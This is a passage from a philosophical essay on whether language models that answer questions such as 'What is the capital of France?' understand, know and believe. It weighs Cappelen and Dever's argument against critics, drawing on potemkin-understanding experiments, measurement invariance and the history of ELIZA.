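# From answering questions to having beliefs: what a language model's answers show about understanding, knowledge and belief

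## The argument from answering questions to holding beliefs

A language model is a neural network, a computing system with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights, trained to predict text. Most people encounter language models as chat assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which are trained further for conversation. These assistants answer questions on almost any subject, usually correctly. Some philosophers conclude that the assistants understand the questions, know the answers and so have beliefs about the world. Others think a system could give all the same answers without understanding, knowing or believing anything.

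A user types "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies "Paris". The reply is correct, but people disagree about whether the model understood the question, and whether it knows or believes that Paris is the capital of France.

### How a model arrives at "Paris"

The software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of the network. In each layer, a mechanism called attention revises the numbers for one token based on other tokens, so that the numbers at the end of the question come to depend on "capital" and "France" together. The network uses these numbers to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The software picks a likely token, here "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the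 computation until the reply is complete. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the two stages of training that produce the weights that make "Paris" likely. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over a body of text, often trillions of words long, so that the network predicts each next token better. The resulting network continues text plausibly but is poor at conversation, and might follow a question about France with one about Germany, as a quiz sheet would. Post-training on sample conversations, and then on people's rankings of alternative replies, makes a helpful answer the likely continuation. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, though a question this easy hardly needs it.

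Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model knows nothing about France because it only predicts tokens. The inference confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does, and it ignores the later training, which has other objectives. Rejecting the inference removes one argument against the model having knowledge, but gives no reason to think that it has any.

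### Understanding, knowledge and belief

In everyday speech, to understand a question is to grasp what is being asked, which includes being able to tell what would count as an answer. To know something is to be right about it, and not by luck. Nobody can know that Lyon is the capital of France, because that is false, and a quiz contestant who picks "Paris" at random doesn't know the capital either. To believe something is to take it to be true. Belief requires less than knowledge, since people can believe things that are false.

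Claims that connect these states differ in strength. One thing entails another when there are no possible exceptions. For example, being a widow entails having been married. Defeasible evidence supports a conclusion that further facts can still overturn. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but the testimony of a neighbour who watched a clear sky all morning may outweigh it. If a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by, that undercuts the evidence instead, because the pavement would be wet whether or not it had rained. Philosophers call both kinds of fact defeaters.

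Psychologists draw a related distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, the behaviour that may reveal or hide it. Millière and Buckner call performance on a task "at best defeasible evidence" of competence. A model may pass a test because the test items were in its training text, or because a superficial pattern happens to match the right answers. It may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

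### Two senses of "display"

People commonly argue that a language model understands because it displays understanding, and that it knows because it displays knowledge. The problem with this short argument is its use of the verb "displays".

On the factive reading, one can display only what one has. A soldier who is too drunk to notice the danger, for example, only seems to display courage. On this reading, the step from "displays knowledge" to "knows" is trivial. But the word "Paris" on the screen is not enough to establish that the model displays knowledge. A sceptic will reply that the model only seems to display it, so the premise itself is in dispute.

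On the other reading, to display knowledge is to behave as people with the knowledge typically behave, whatever lies behind the behaviour. An actor who plays a surgeon convincingly displays surgical knowledge in this sense. The premise is then easy to grant, because the model does produce what a person who knew some geography would produce. But the step from "displays knowledge" to "knows" now needs an argument. Neither reading makes both the premise and the step easy to accept, and the short argument is persuasive mainly when a reader accepts the premise on the behavioural reading and draws the conclusion on the factive one.

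The verb "answer" also has a weaker and a fuller sense that are easy to confuse. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, separate whether a chatbot's output is a meaningful, true sentence from whether the chatbot means anything by it. They argue that the output has its ordinary meaning because it consists of conventional forms with the right causal history and fits properly into the discourse, and that this requires no mind or intention in the machine. If they are right, "Paris" can be a true answer to the user's question in roughly the way that an automatic sign at a railway station, which nobody credits with knowledge, gives a true answer to a traveller who wonders whether the trains are running. In the fuller sense, answering means responding to a question one has understood, and the argument for belief needs this sense.

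### The observation premise and the network premise

The most ambitious attempt to supply the missing argument is *Going Whole Hog*, in which the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) defend the view that ChatGPT and similar systems are full linguistic and cognitive agents. The text is a book manuscript from April 2025. Cappelen's web page *Philosophy of AI* lists the book as forthcoming, and Stone and Stojnić still called it upcoming in June 2026.

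Cappelen and Dever start from the observation premise, which says that models understand and answer the questions people ask them. Their leading example is a model that answers "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France. They add that models make suggestions, tell jokes and acknowledge mistakes, as when a user points out that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*. They mean "observation" literally. The user can see that the model has answered, much as one sees that a shop assistant has answered, without first consulting a theory of mind or inspecting the network. Cappelen and Dever thus begin from the factive side, since they think one observes that the model understands. Many critics reject that claim.

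The other half of the argument is the network premise, according to which mental features come connected, so that whoever finds one can expect others. Three of the links lead towards belief:

- From understanding to meanings: whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and how those meanings combine into the meanings of sentences.
- From answers to knowledge: whatever answers a variety of questions on a topic, and does so reliably and correctly, knows things about that topic.
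- From knowledge to belief: whatever knows something also believes it.

Further links run from answering to action, from action to intention and from intention to goals, and eventually to reasoning.

As worded, the link from answers to knowledge requires reliable success over a variety of questions, so answering "Paris" once is not enough. The model must also do well on Spain and Peru, and presumably cope with a country such as Bolivia, where the question has no simple answer. Even then, the link shows only that the model knows things about capitals. A pupil who gets nineteen out of twenty capitals right surely knows some capitals, but may still have guessed Paris. To conclude that the model believes Paris is the capital of France, we must also assume that this answer came from the same source as the others and was not a lucky exception. That is a modest assumption for France, but it matters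 more for obscure questions, where a model's record is patchier.

Cappelen and Dever defend the whole package at once because its parts support one another. Beliefs help to guide action, so the case for beliefs is stronger if there are actions. Actions are things done for reasons, so the case for actions is stronger if there are reasons, and the other parts are linked in similar ways. This mutual support is valuable when each part also has evidence of its own. It is less valuable when the same body of conversation supplies all the evidence, because any doubt about whether the conversation is what it seems to be then affects every part.

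A reader can also accept the argument as far as belief without accepting the later links to intentions and goals, because the earlier links do not depend on them. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues defend a more modest position of this kind. They hold that the ordinary practice of attributing minds gives a defeasible basis for attributing states such as knowledge, belief and desire to models, so long as one understands those states in undemanding terms. They urge more caution about conscious experience, and they compare models with animals, since people attribute beliefs to a dog without supposing that those beliefs work exactly as a human's do.

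### Evidence, with no theory of what belief is

Although each link in the network premise has the form "anything that does this also has that", Cappelen and Dever describe the links as reasonable transitions that strong contrary evidence could block, not as entailments. For example, when we see an action, we reasonably conclude that an intention guides it. We would need strong evidence to conclude otherwise, even if an action without an intention is possible in principle.

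Cappelen and Dever insist on this point because early readers took the argument for a crude form of functionalism. Functionalists hold that a mental state consists in its causal role. To believe that it is raining, for example, is to be in a state that rain typically causes and that, together with a wish to stay dry, leads one to take an umbrella. So for a functionalist, beliefs, desires and actions must occur together. Donald Davidson argued for a similar connection on different grounds, claiming that someone can have false beliefs only if most of their beliefs are true. Cappelen and Dever take no side on whether any such theory is correct. They say that even a radical follower of Jerry Fodor, who thinks that a creature could have one mental state and no others, can accept their argument, since we are unlikely to meet such a creature.

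They compare this to a murder case in which we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand and conclude that he is the killer. Someone could hold a knife over a corpse and be innocent, but that possibility alone gives us no reason to doubt Jones's guilt, since we already knew that evidence can mislead. They answer the well-known thought experiments about mindless talkers in the same way, arguing that the possibility alone of a system that talks as we do but has no mind gives no reason to doubt that the model understands. A sceptic has to find a particular feature that people have, show that nothing without it can have mental states, and show that models lack it.

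This makes the argument harder to refute with an imaginary case. It also changes what the argument can deliver, in two respects.

When the steps from answering to knowing to believing rest on evidence rather than entailment, uncertainty accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.9 probability that the model answered in the full sense, a 0.9 probability that it knows if it answered, and a 0.9 probability that it believes if it both answered and knows. The probability that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If knowledge entails belief, the last factor is 1 and the figure rises to 0.81. The model might believe without knowing, so these figures are lower limits for the probability that it believes. The calculation also depends on using the right conditional probabilities. Being a bird is good evidence of being able to fly, but not for a bird already known to be a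 penguin. Likewise, anyone who applies "what answers reliably, knows" to a language model has to ask how strongly reliable answering indicates knowledge in language models, not just in answerers in general.

The other concerns the strength of the evidence. In the odds form of Bayes's theorem, an observation E multiplies the odds that the model knows (K) by the ratio P(E | K) / P(E | not K). Jones looks guilty because innocent people very seldom stand over corpses holding knives, and we have ample experience of innocent people. For the model, the important quantity is P(E | not K), the probability that a system trained on trillions of words would give these same answers without knowing anything. The parties disagree about this probability, and they have no body of settled cases from which to estimate it.

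Stone and Stojnić make a different objection. Engineers know in outline how ChatGPT works, so anyone who credits it with intentions to communicate should say what those intentions could be in such a machine, and they find that Cappelen and Dever don't explore this. That is a fair description of the book but a weaker objection to its argument, because people recognised one another's beliefs and intentions for millennia without any account of what such states are in a brain. The objection becomes stronger only if the known mechanism seems to be the wrong kind of thing to have such states. Stone and Stojnić think it does seem wrong for communicative intentions, because the reward model that steers a chatbot's training scores particular stretches of text, and nothing guarantees that it consistently favours text that conveys any particular proposition.

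### The reductionist, the atomist and the humanist

Cappelen and Dever sort their opponents by the point at which they leave the argument.

The reductionist rejects the first step of the argument, denying that the model understood or answered anything. Emily Bender and her colleagues come close to this position in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots". The passages that Stone and Stojnić quote from it describe the apparent meaning of machine-made text as an illusion that arises from the reader's own command of language.

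The atomist grants that the model understood the question and answered it, but denies that anything further follows. On this view, the model may answer questions without knowing or believing anything.

The humanist agrees that these features normally come together but holds that models are too unlike us to have knowledge or belief, because they lack some precondition. Proposed preconditions include a body, contact with the things that words refer to, justification for what one says, and the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. Critics name something that models lack and defenders dispute it, an exchange Cappelen and Dever call the Game of Lacks. Some humanists argue that answering requires knowing and the model can't know, so they agree with the reductionist that it did not really answer. Others treat the model as an abnormal case in which the usual links fail, and agree with the atomist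 that it answered without knowing.

Someone who says "it answered, but it doesn't know" may have a reason for saying so, or may only be refusing to infer that it knows from the fact that it answered. Cappelen and Dever are replying to people who only refuse the inference.

### The reply to the atomist

Cappelen and Dever's atomist, Adam, asks Claude for the capital of Spain and gets "Madrid". He agrees that Claude has answered his question but denies that Claude knows the capital of Spain. Cappelen and Dever ask how Adam finds out what anybody knows. Teachers set tests because correct answers indicate knowledge. If a friend can tell us who directed *Pierrot le Fou*, we conclude that she knows about French film, and we go back to her with the next question. Adam would need the same kind of inference, from something observable to something mental, if he preferred to rely on what people do.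 He would have to infer that a woman who opens the safe knows the combination, or that a man who is looking out of the window knows that it is raining. Without any inferences of this kind, we could not find out what other people know.

This is a convincing reply to someone who rejects the links everywhere, but hardly anyone does. Adam more likely accepts the inference for pupils and film buffs but not for Claude. Cappelen and Dever say that, unless he has a reason for drawing the line there, he is guilty of special pleading, because he exempts one case from a standard he applies to all the others.

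They add that his position turns Claude's success into a mystery, because knowing geography would explain Claude's correct answers and lead us to expect more, while without that knowledge each one looks like a fluke. This part of the reply is weaker, since Adam can explain the correct answers, and predict more of them, by pointing out that Claude's training text paired the countries with their capitals many thousands of times. But that doesn't settle the matter in his favour. Schooling explains why a child says "Paris", and we conclude that she knows the answer because she was taught it. We can test Adam's explanation against knowledge only where the two predict different things. If Claude did well on familiar wordings and badly on unfamiliar ones that call for the same fact, that would favour Adam's explanation.

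### Is it special pleading to treat models differently?

Grzankowski and colleagues endorse the general principle behind the charge. Following Alan Turing, they hold that, all else equal, we should apply the same standards to machines as to people and animals, and should attribute a mind to anything that appears to have one unless something defeats the attribution. But they also illustrate how the standard works for people with the example of a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that he has mastered arithmetic, then learns that he performs at chance on other instructors' tests. She begins to wonder whether he has been cheating, or whether she has been reusing questions that he had memorised. So a person's correct answers count as evidence of knowledge only while no rival explanation does better, and we apply the same standard to a language model when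 we ask whether a rival explanation does better for its answers.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a general reason to think that one might. They start by asking why exams work. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, yet a good mark is convincing because, they argue, people misunderstand things in few and orderly ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

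Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this argument. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 or 0 to each string relevant to the concept, such as a definition or an example, according to whether it counts the string as valid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that human beings might have. A keystone set S is a smallest collection of strings such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on S is identical to f*. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. A model's interpretation may come from a different set, F_l, and it could agree with f* on all of S while differing elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the legend. They conclude that human exams are valid for models if F_l = F_h. That condition is stronger than necessary.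 Models might misunderstand a concept in ways no human would, and the exam would still be valid if every such misunderstanding led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question.

The team therefore asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to apply them by classifying examples, generating new ones and editing given ones. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the generating tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. On classification they scored 0.55 on an error scale where 1 is chance performance, which means they got about 28 per cent of items wrong. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme that fitted it, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

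*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the experiment has no human comparison group to show how often. (The post also halves all three error rates to undo the scaling, although according to the note to the results, only the classification rate was scaled.) The objection seriously weakens the claim that no human would produce such a combination of answers. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now several generations old, so the percentages don't describe their successors. The argument about exams, however, does not depend on the percentages.

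Researchers on psychological measurement reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number, even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that a test calibrated on one population measures the same trait in another only if it has measurement invariance, which means that among subjects with the same level y of the underlying trait ξ, the distribution of answers X must not depend on the group g, or F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y). Their example is personality. Questionnaires often include reverse-scored items, so a model that picks the same option every time can get a mid-range score close to the human average, and its "human-like personality" is a by-product of the scoring. This is relevant to Adam because psychologists devised the requirement for comparing groups of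 people, such as men and women or native and non-native speakers, so demanding it for models as well applies an existing standard to them rather than a special one.

These worries may not all carry over to the answer "Paris". Sühr and colleagues are concerned with traits that researchers infer from patterns across many answers, and a teacher who asks a child for the capital of France is not estimating a trait. Mancoridis and colleagues expressly set aside single facts, such as the year of Lincoln's birth, because they involve no general rule that one could misapply. But their worry does apply to the concept of a capital. A model might answer "Paris" and define "capital" correctly, yet make mistakes when asked whether a country's largest city must be its capital, or what would change if the French government moved to Lyon. One can find out whether a given model makes these mistakes by asking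 it such questions.

Cappelen and Dever can't easily dismiss such worries, because they share the thought behind them. Early in the book they warn against measuring possibly alien minds with benchmarks made for human ones. Their concern is unfair failure, as when imaginary aliens with perfect recall decide that forgetful humans can't have minds. But if human tests can produce unfair failures, they can also produce undeserved passes, and the reply to Adam relies mostly on the analogy with students' tests.

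Adam is therefore guilty of special pleading if he declines to infer knowledge from a model's right answers without saying why they might be a poorer guide to knowledge in models than in pupils. He can answer the charge by giving a reason, but then he has given up atomism, because he accepts that answers are evidence of knowledge and claims to have found a defeater. He now has to show that the defeater applies to this model and to the question he asked it.

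## Whether we can observe that a model understood the question

The reply to Adam rests on the assumption that Claude answered his question in the fuller sense, which means that it understood the question and responded to it. The reductionist denies this. Cappelen and Dever think users can see that a model has understood them without needing an argument, but they also offer an argument for the reductionist.

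### The detector argument

The argument starts from the claim that people are excellent at detecting minds. When someone uses this ability and judges that a thing says or believes something, the judgement is strong evidence that it does. Many people have used the ability on language models and judged that the models say and believe things. So there is a vast amount of strong evidence that they do, and we should conclude that they do unless other evidence outweighs it.

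If pressed, Cappelen and Dever would say that our ability to tell whether something has a mind is "well over 99%" reliable. They ask how often we mistake a person for a mindless object or think a refrigerator has a mind. They think we make more mistakes about whether a bird is a robin than about whether it has a mind.

The figure is plausible for people and refrigerators, but it doesn't measure how reliably we judge language models. Someone could follow the crude rule that something has a mind if and only if it can hold a conversation. If she judged 1,000 people, 1,000 refrigerators and two mindless chatbots, she would be wrong only about the chatbots, and so right 99.9 per cent of the time. But her verdict on the next chatbot would be no evidence of whether it had a mind, because she would give the same verdict either way. Until recently almost everything that could hold a conversation was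 a person, so people had little chance to find out whether they follow a better rule than hers.

Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that we may be good at recognising minds only because we are good at recognising people. They reply that we also attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This suggests that we don't rely on a human body as the cue. We might still rely on conversation, since these creatures usually talk.

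People do much worse when they have only text to go on. Slashdot's *1960s Chatbot ELIZA Beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 In a Recent Turing Test Study* describes a 2023 experiment at UC San Diego in which participants judged whether they were chatting with a person or a program. They recognised other people as people only 63 per cent of the time. This doesn't refute the figure of 99 per cent, because participants were judging whether something was human rather than whether it had a mind, and they had reason to be suspicious. But it does suggest that much of our everyday accuracy comes from seeing bodies and knowing whom we are talking to, which a chat window doesn't let us do.

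### ELIZA and the vice-president

The most awkward case for the detector argument is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. It looked for keywords in the user's sentence and built a reply from stock phrases and the user's own words. Cappelen and Dever agree that ELIZA had no beliefs and said nothing, but they reply that it fooled people only briefly, if at all. In the most persuasive case they know of, a company vice-president exchanged messages with ELIZA without realising it was a program, but after four sentences from it he replied "this is ridiculous" and asked to talk in person.

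The exchange was short, but that doesn't show that the vice-president had corrected his mistake. He worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman, a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the programmer Bernie Cosell had written a near-copy of ELIZA, as *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) recounts. He came in one Saturday morning hoping to use a computer for a demonstration, and mistook the program for his colleague Daniel Bobrow, according to *A Turing Test Passed*, which records Bobrow's account. He had noticed that the replies were ridiculous, but his request to talk in person suggests he still thought a person was writing them.

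Users' expectations seem to have mattered as much as time. In *How My Program Passed the Turing Test*, Mark Humphrys describes an ELIZA-like program that he put online in 1989, where users did not expect to meet bots. He considers their surprise crucial to the program's success.

These people mistook a program for a person, whereas users of ChatGPT usually know that it is a program and credit the program itself with understanding. A closer precedent is the people who wanted to be alone with ELIZA, mentioned in the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Their behaviour is hard to interpret, since people also want privacy for a diary and don't think that the diary understands them. Weizenbaum was interested in such reactions. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum never meant to invent a chatbot and built ELIZA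 as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret. The anecdotes don't show how long a typical user stayed convinced, so they give little support to the claim that the error was always brief.

A more serious difficulty is that we recognise the error partly because we know how ELIZA worked. Cappelen and Dever say that our considered judgements are the reliable ones, and that everyone now recognises that ELIZA had no mind. But they themselves describe ELIZA by its mechanism, as a program that produced canned output by simple rules. If knowing the mechanism can overturn a first impression of ELIZA, it might also overturn a first impression of ChatGPT. Yet for language models, Cappelen and Dever appeal to the "immediate, prereflective way" in which users experience a conversation, which is the kind of impression that ELIZA's users had to give up.

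Their argument about exposure is better. Far more people have talked to language models than ever talked to ELIZA, and for far longer. A long conversation with ELIZA soon reveals its tricks, but many people who have used current models for years still say that the models understand them. This is some evidence that the models do, though weaker evidence than a tested detector would provide.

### Finding frogs without a theory of frogs

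Cappelen and Dever also have a general reason for starting with observation. They use the term "the Reverse" for the opposite procedure, in which we first work out what understanding is and then check whether models have it. Biologists find and examine frogs before they have a theory of what makes something a frog. Similarly, if we want to know whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. We don't need a theory of Mandarin first, and linguists still disagree about what form the grammatical rules of any language take.

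This works well for frogs because people agree about which animals are frogs, but it is less useful for disputed specimens. Grzankowski and colleagues mention kelp, which many people take for a plant, although scientists have concluded that it isn't one. To settle such a case, one has to study undisputed plants, learn what unites them, and check whether kelp has it too, because looking at the kelp isn't enough. The same approach to minds would study understanding in people and animals first, then use what we learn to judge models. That is a mild form of the Reverse, and it doesn't require a finished theory of understanding.

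The test for Nora relies on our knowing that she is human. We have long experience of what it takes for a human to chat in Mandarin, but that experience may not carry over to a system that could do it another way.

Cappelen and Dever also use the example of a walking robot. We can see that it walks without having a theory of walking, and so we learn that walking doesn't require muscles. But a robot that moves along on its legs in the right way is walking, whatever is going on inside it, whereas Cappelen and Dever think there is more to being in a mental state than seeming to be in it. They also accept that a later theory might show that some of our early observations were mistaken. So they need a reason to trust the observation that a model understood the question, and the robot example doesn't give them one.

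### Does the premise beg the question?

An argument begs the question if it relies on a premise that nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion. "The model understood my question" looks like such a premise in a dispute with a reductionist. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this problem with the Loch Ness monster. Someone who doubts that the monster exists will also doubt that anyone has seen it, so citing sightings won't persuade them. One can instead cite reports of sightings, since the sceptic agrees that people have made them. The detector argument likewise begins with people's judgements that models understand, and reductionists can agree that people make those judgements.

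The detector argument therefore avoids begging the question, but users' judgements are only weak evidence for its conclusion if users would be likely to make the same judgements about models that didn't understand. The number of judgements matters less. Cappelen and Dever stress how many users, in how many countries and languages, describe models as understanding them. But a straight stick half under water looks bent to everyone, and the millionth report that it is bent adds almost nothing to the first, because the same cause misleads everyone. If fluent replies give a false impression of understanding, they probably give it to most users, so agreement among users can't rule this out.

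Cappelen and Dever could instead use a weaker sense of "observe", which they say is enough for their purposes. In this sense, to observe that a model understood is to take its understanding as a starting point because it is so apparent. That is reasonable for people who find it apparent, but it gives the reductionist, who doesn't, no reason to change her mind.

### Do people mean it when they say "it understood me"?

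The detector argument also assumes that users mean what they say. They may be speaking loosely, as people do when they call a lawnmower uncooperative, or say that dinner will be ready in an hour when it will take 55 minutes. Cappelen and Dever propose several tests for whether someone is speaking loosely.

People readily retract loose talk when someone challenges it. In dialogues that Cappelen and Dever made up, a man who says his refrigerator is angry with him admits, when asked whether refrigerators can get angry, that he only means the ice machine is faulty. But a man who says ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London insists that it did, and describes the directions. Their examples about models use the words "told", "find" and "conversation", but never "understood". Someone who insists that ChatGPT told her the way might well hesitate if asked whether it really understood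 her.

We can also use words to adjust how loosely we are speaking, as when we say dinner will be ready in "roughly" or "exactly" an hour. But we don't say that Claude "roughly answered" a question to mean that it did something a bit like answering. Other phrases give less clear results. "Strictly speaking, it didn't understand me" sounds natural when said of a chatbot, whether or not it is true. So does "It more or less understood me", but we say the same of people, because understanding comes in degrees. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that neither people nor machines can achieve absolute understanding, and that how much is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation.

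Cappelen and Dever also cite as evidence sentences such as "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude". If "answered" were literal for Simon and loose for Claude, the sentence should sound odd, but it doesn't.

Together these tests make it unlikely that "Claude answered my question" is loose talk. But the sentence could be literally true in a weaker sense of "answer", which also applies to an automatic sign at a railway station. A traveller can say that the guard told her the train was late and so did the sign. If challenged, she will stand by this and repeat the sign's message, but she doesn't think the sign has a mind. Her sentence is still literal even though the guard did more than it reports. So the tests can show that people speak literally when they say a model answered, without showing that they think the model understood.

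Cappelen and Dever also object that loose talk normally has a precise counterpart, such as the exact time of dinner, whereas nobody gives the precise version of "Claude answered my question". But some specialists do, including the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he suggests saying that, given a certain prompt, "ChatGPT's weights predispose it to emit the string XYZ", and admits that the everyday version is easier to say. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) gives researchers sample descriptions of models that avoid human-like terms. A more exact description doesn't make the everyday one false, though. We could describe two people's conversation in terms of neurons and sound waves, and they would still have understood each other.

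Another suggestion, which Cappelen and Dever find in work by Mallory, is that users are playing a game of make-believe. Children at a pretend tea party treat leaves as cups, so when a leaf blows away, someone in the game has lost a cup. Similarly, users treat the model's text as if someone had said it. Cappelen and Dever answer that users don't think they are pretending, can't seem to stop, and never change the rules, whereas children can decide that a broom that was a horse is now a dragon.

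This is a good reply to the pretence view, but people could be doing something other than pretending or judging. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) cites social psychology research according to which people treat computers as social partners, and even attribute personalities to them, while knowing they are machines. If people talk about models partly out of a similar habit, they are neither pretending nor reporting a considered judgement.

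### What counts of human-like wording show

Cappelen and Dever cite the same study by Cheng and colleagues as evidence that people widely describe models in mental terms. The study measures how much a sentence's wording presents a system as human. In a sentence such as "the model struggles with long inputs", the software hides "the model" and uses a small language model to estimate how likely different pronouns are to fill the gap. The score is A = log(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun)). At 0, "he" or "she" is as likely as "it", and at 1 it is about 2.7 times as likely. Cheng and colleagues scored sentences about algorithms, models and other systems in about 600,000 research abstracts in computer science and statistics, 55,000 in computational linguistics, and nearly 14,000 news headlines about the research. Scores in the abstracts rose between 2007 and 2023. Papers about language models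 scored higher than other papers, and headlines scored higher than abstracts.

Cappelen and Dever take these results to reflect a shared understanding of what models are. But the score depends on a sentence's wording, not on what the writer believes. One high-scoring example begins "Large language models don't actually think", and another is about a system that "must decide" which server should handle a job. Human-like wording also isn't the norm. In a random sample of the sentences, which covered systems of all kinds, the average score was −3.28, so "it" was typically about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she".

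In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) extended the count to the end of 2024 with a simpler measure, the share of abstracts containing at least one sentence that scores above zero. Between January 2023 and December 2024, that share rose from 34 to 40 per cent among computer science abstracts, and from just over 40 to 48 per cent among those that mention large language models. In an earlier and much smaller count, *Deanthropomorphising NLP* found human-like terminology in 32 of 81 papers. So the wording is common and has become more so, but about half of the abstracts on language models don't use it. Ibrahim and Cheng explain it as an automatic response that even experts have. A rival explanation is that experts and users are detecting minds, and the counts are consistent with both.

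Choosing between them would require asking people what they mean. In 2025 Grzankowski and colleagues knew of no systematic study of what scientists mean when they use mental terms for models, and they recommend taking such statements literally until someone proposes a better interpretation. Cappelen and Dever cite a 2023 survey in which 10.5 per cent of American adults thought that ChatGPT was sentient. But someone can think that a model understands questions without thinking that it feels anything, so the survey doesn't show what people mean when they say that a model understands.

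### Shanahan's case for caution

Words like "thinks" may mislead users, whatever users mean by them. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) begins with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent. Saying "My phone thinks we're in the car park" is harmless, since nobody then tries to reason with the phone. The same shorthand is riskier with language models because they behave so much like people that it encourages users to expect everything else that goes with thinking in a person.

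Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says "Burundi". She gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Bob realises that a person is asking, wants to inform her, and could look the answer up or argue about it. Shanahan holds that BOT has no idea that anyone is asking and cannot check its answer against the world. So although it is natural to say that both of them "knew" the answer, using the word in the same sense for both suggests several false things about BOT.

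Shanahan asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and he thinks that this is a matter of degree. Many readers took him to be saying that something that only predicts text can't have beliefs, a reading he later rejected. The word fits best when someone finds something out and acts differently as a result, as when you are asked whether a pot is full and go over to look. A bare language model, which only turns text into probabilities, is very far from this. A chatbot is a little closer, systems that take in images, look up web pages or run code are closer still, and robots are closest. Many of today's assistants can do all of these things except move about, so by Shanahan's standard, using the word for them calls for less caution than using it for BOT.

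Shanahan also suggests a better test than retraction, which is whether we still want to use a word for something once we know more about what it is like. In the refrigerator and Heathrow dialogues, the challenger gives the speaker no new information. ELIZA fails Shanahan's test, since people who learn how it worked generally stop saying that it understood anyone. Well-informed people disagree about current models. Cappelen and Dever know how the models work and still say that the models understand, while others who know the same facts do not. Neither side can settle this by telling the other to look again.

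### Attribution by default

In such cases, Grzankowski and colleagues attribute a mind by default to whatever appears to have one, unless there is a defeater. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagines a pen-pal we have written to all our lives. We would be sure that he had a mind without ever having seen him, and it would be arbitrary to deny it just because he turned out to be a machine. But we would have a reason to deny it if we also discovered a better explanation for his letters.

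This argument is more cautious than the detector argument. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that everyone who credits models with minds could be wrong, as a newcomer to ELIZA might be. They use ordinary judgements mainly as evidence about what words such as "belief" and "desire" mean. If people readily apply these words to models, a theory that rules this out departs from ordinary usage, and its supporters need to justify the departure.

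The default covers only undemanding mental states. On one account, for example, a belief is just an internal state that has a content, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Consciousness, rational deliberation and moral agency seem to demand much more, so everyday judgements are weaker evidence for them. One might object that any model will have beliefs if we define belief modestly enough, which would make the conclusion trivial. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the modest account picks out a real kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. Whether a given model has such states is then a factual question, and it may turn out not to have them.

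They don't say whether understanding is as undemanding as knowledge and belief, although the observation premise is about understanding. If understanding a question means being able to tell what would count as an answer, it seems no more demanding than knowledge, and the default should cover it. If it also requires a conscious grasp of the question, the default does not apply, and the reply "Paris" gives us much less reason to think the model understood. Even if understanding is undemanding, a defeater could overturn the attribution. Critics have proposed several, including the models' failures on related questions and their training on human text, which may have taught them to write like someone who understands.

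## From understanding a question to knowing what its words mean

If a model understands the question "What is the capital of France?", then by the first link in Cappelen and Dever's network premise, it knows what "capital" and "France" mean. The argument for belief doesn't need this link. A Frenchwoman who speaks no English knows that Paris is the capital of France without knowing the English word "capital", and no step from answering to knowing to believing is about words. But critics can use the link in reverse to argue that the observation premise is false. If understanding a question requires knowing what its words mean, and a model can't know that, then the model didn't understand the question.

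### Using a word, knowing its meaning and consciously grasping it

When we say that someone appreciates what "capital" means, we might mean that she uses the word correctly. She applies it to Paris and Lima but not to Lyon, and responds sensibly when other people use it. We might instead mean that she knows the word means, roughly, a country's official seat of government. Or we might mean that she consciously grasps the meaning, so that the idea of a seat of government comes to mind when she hears the word. These usually go together in people, but not always. A pupil may sort capitals from other cities from memory without knowing what makes a city a capital, and a fluent speaker may use the word without thinking about its meaning.

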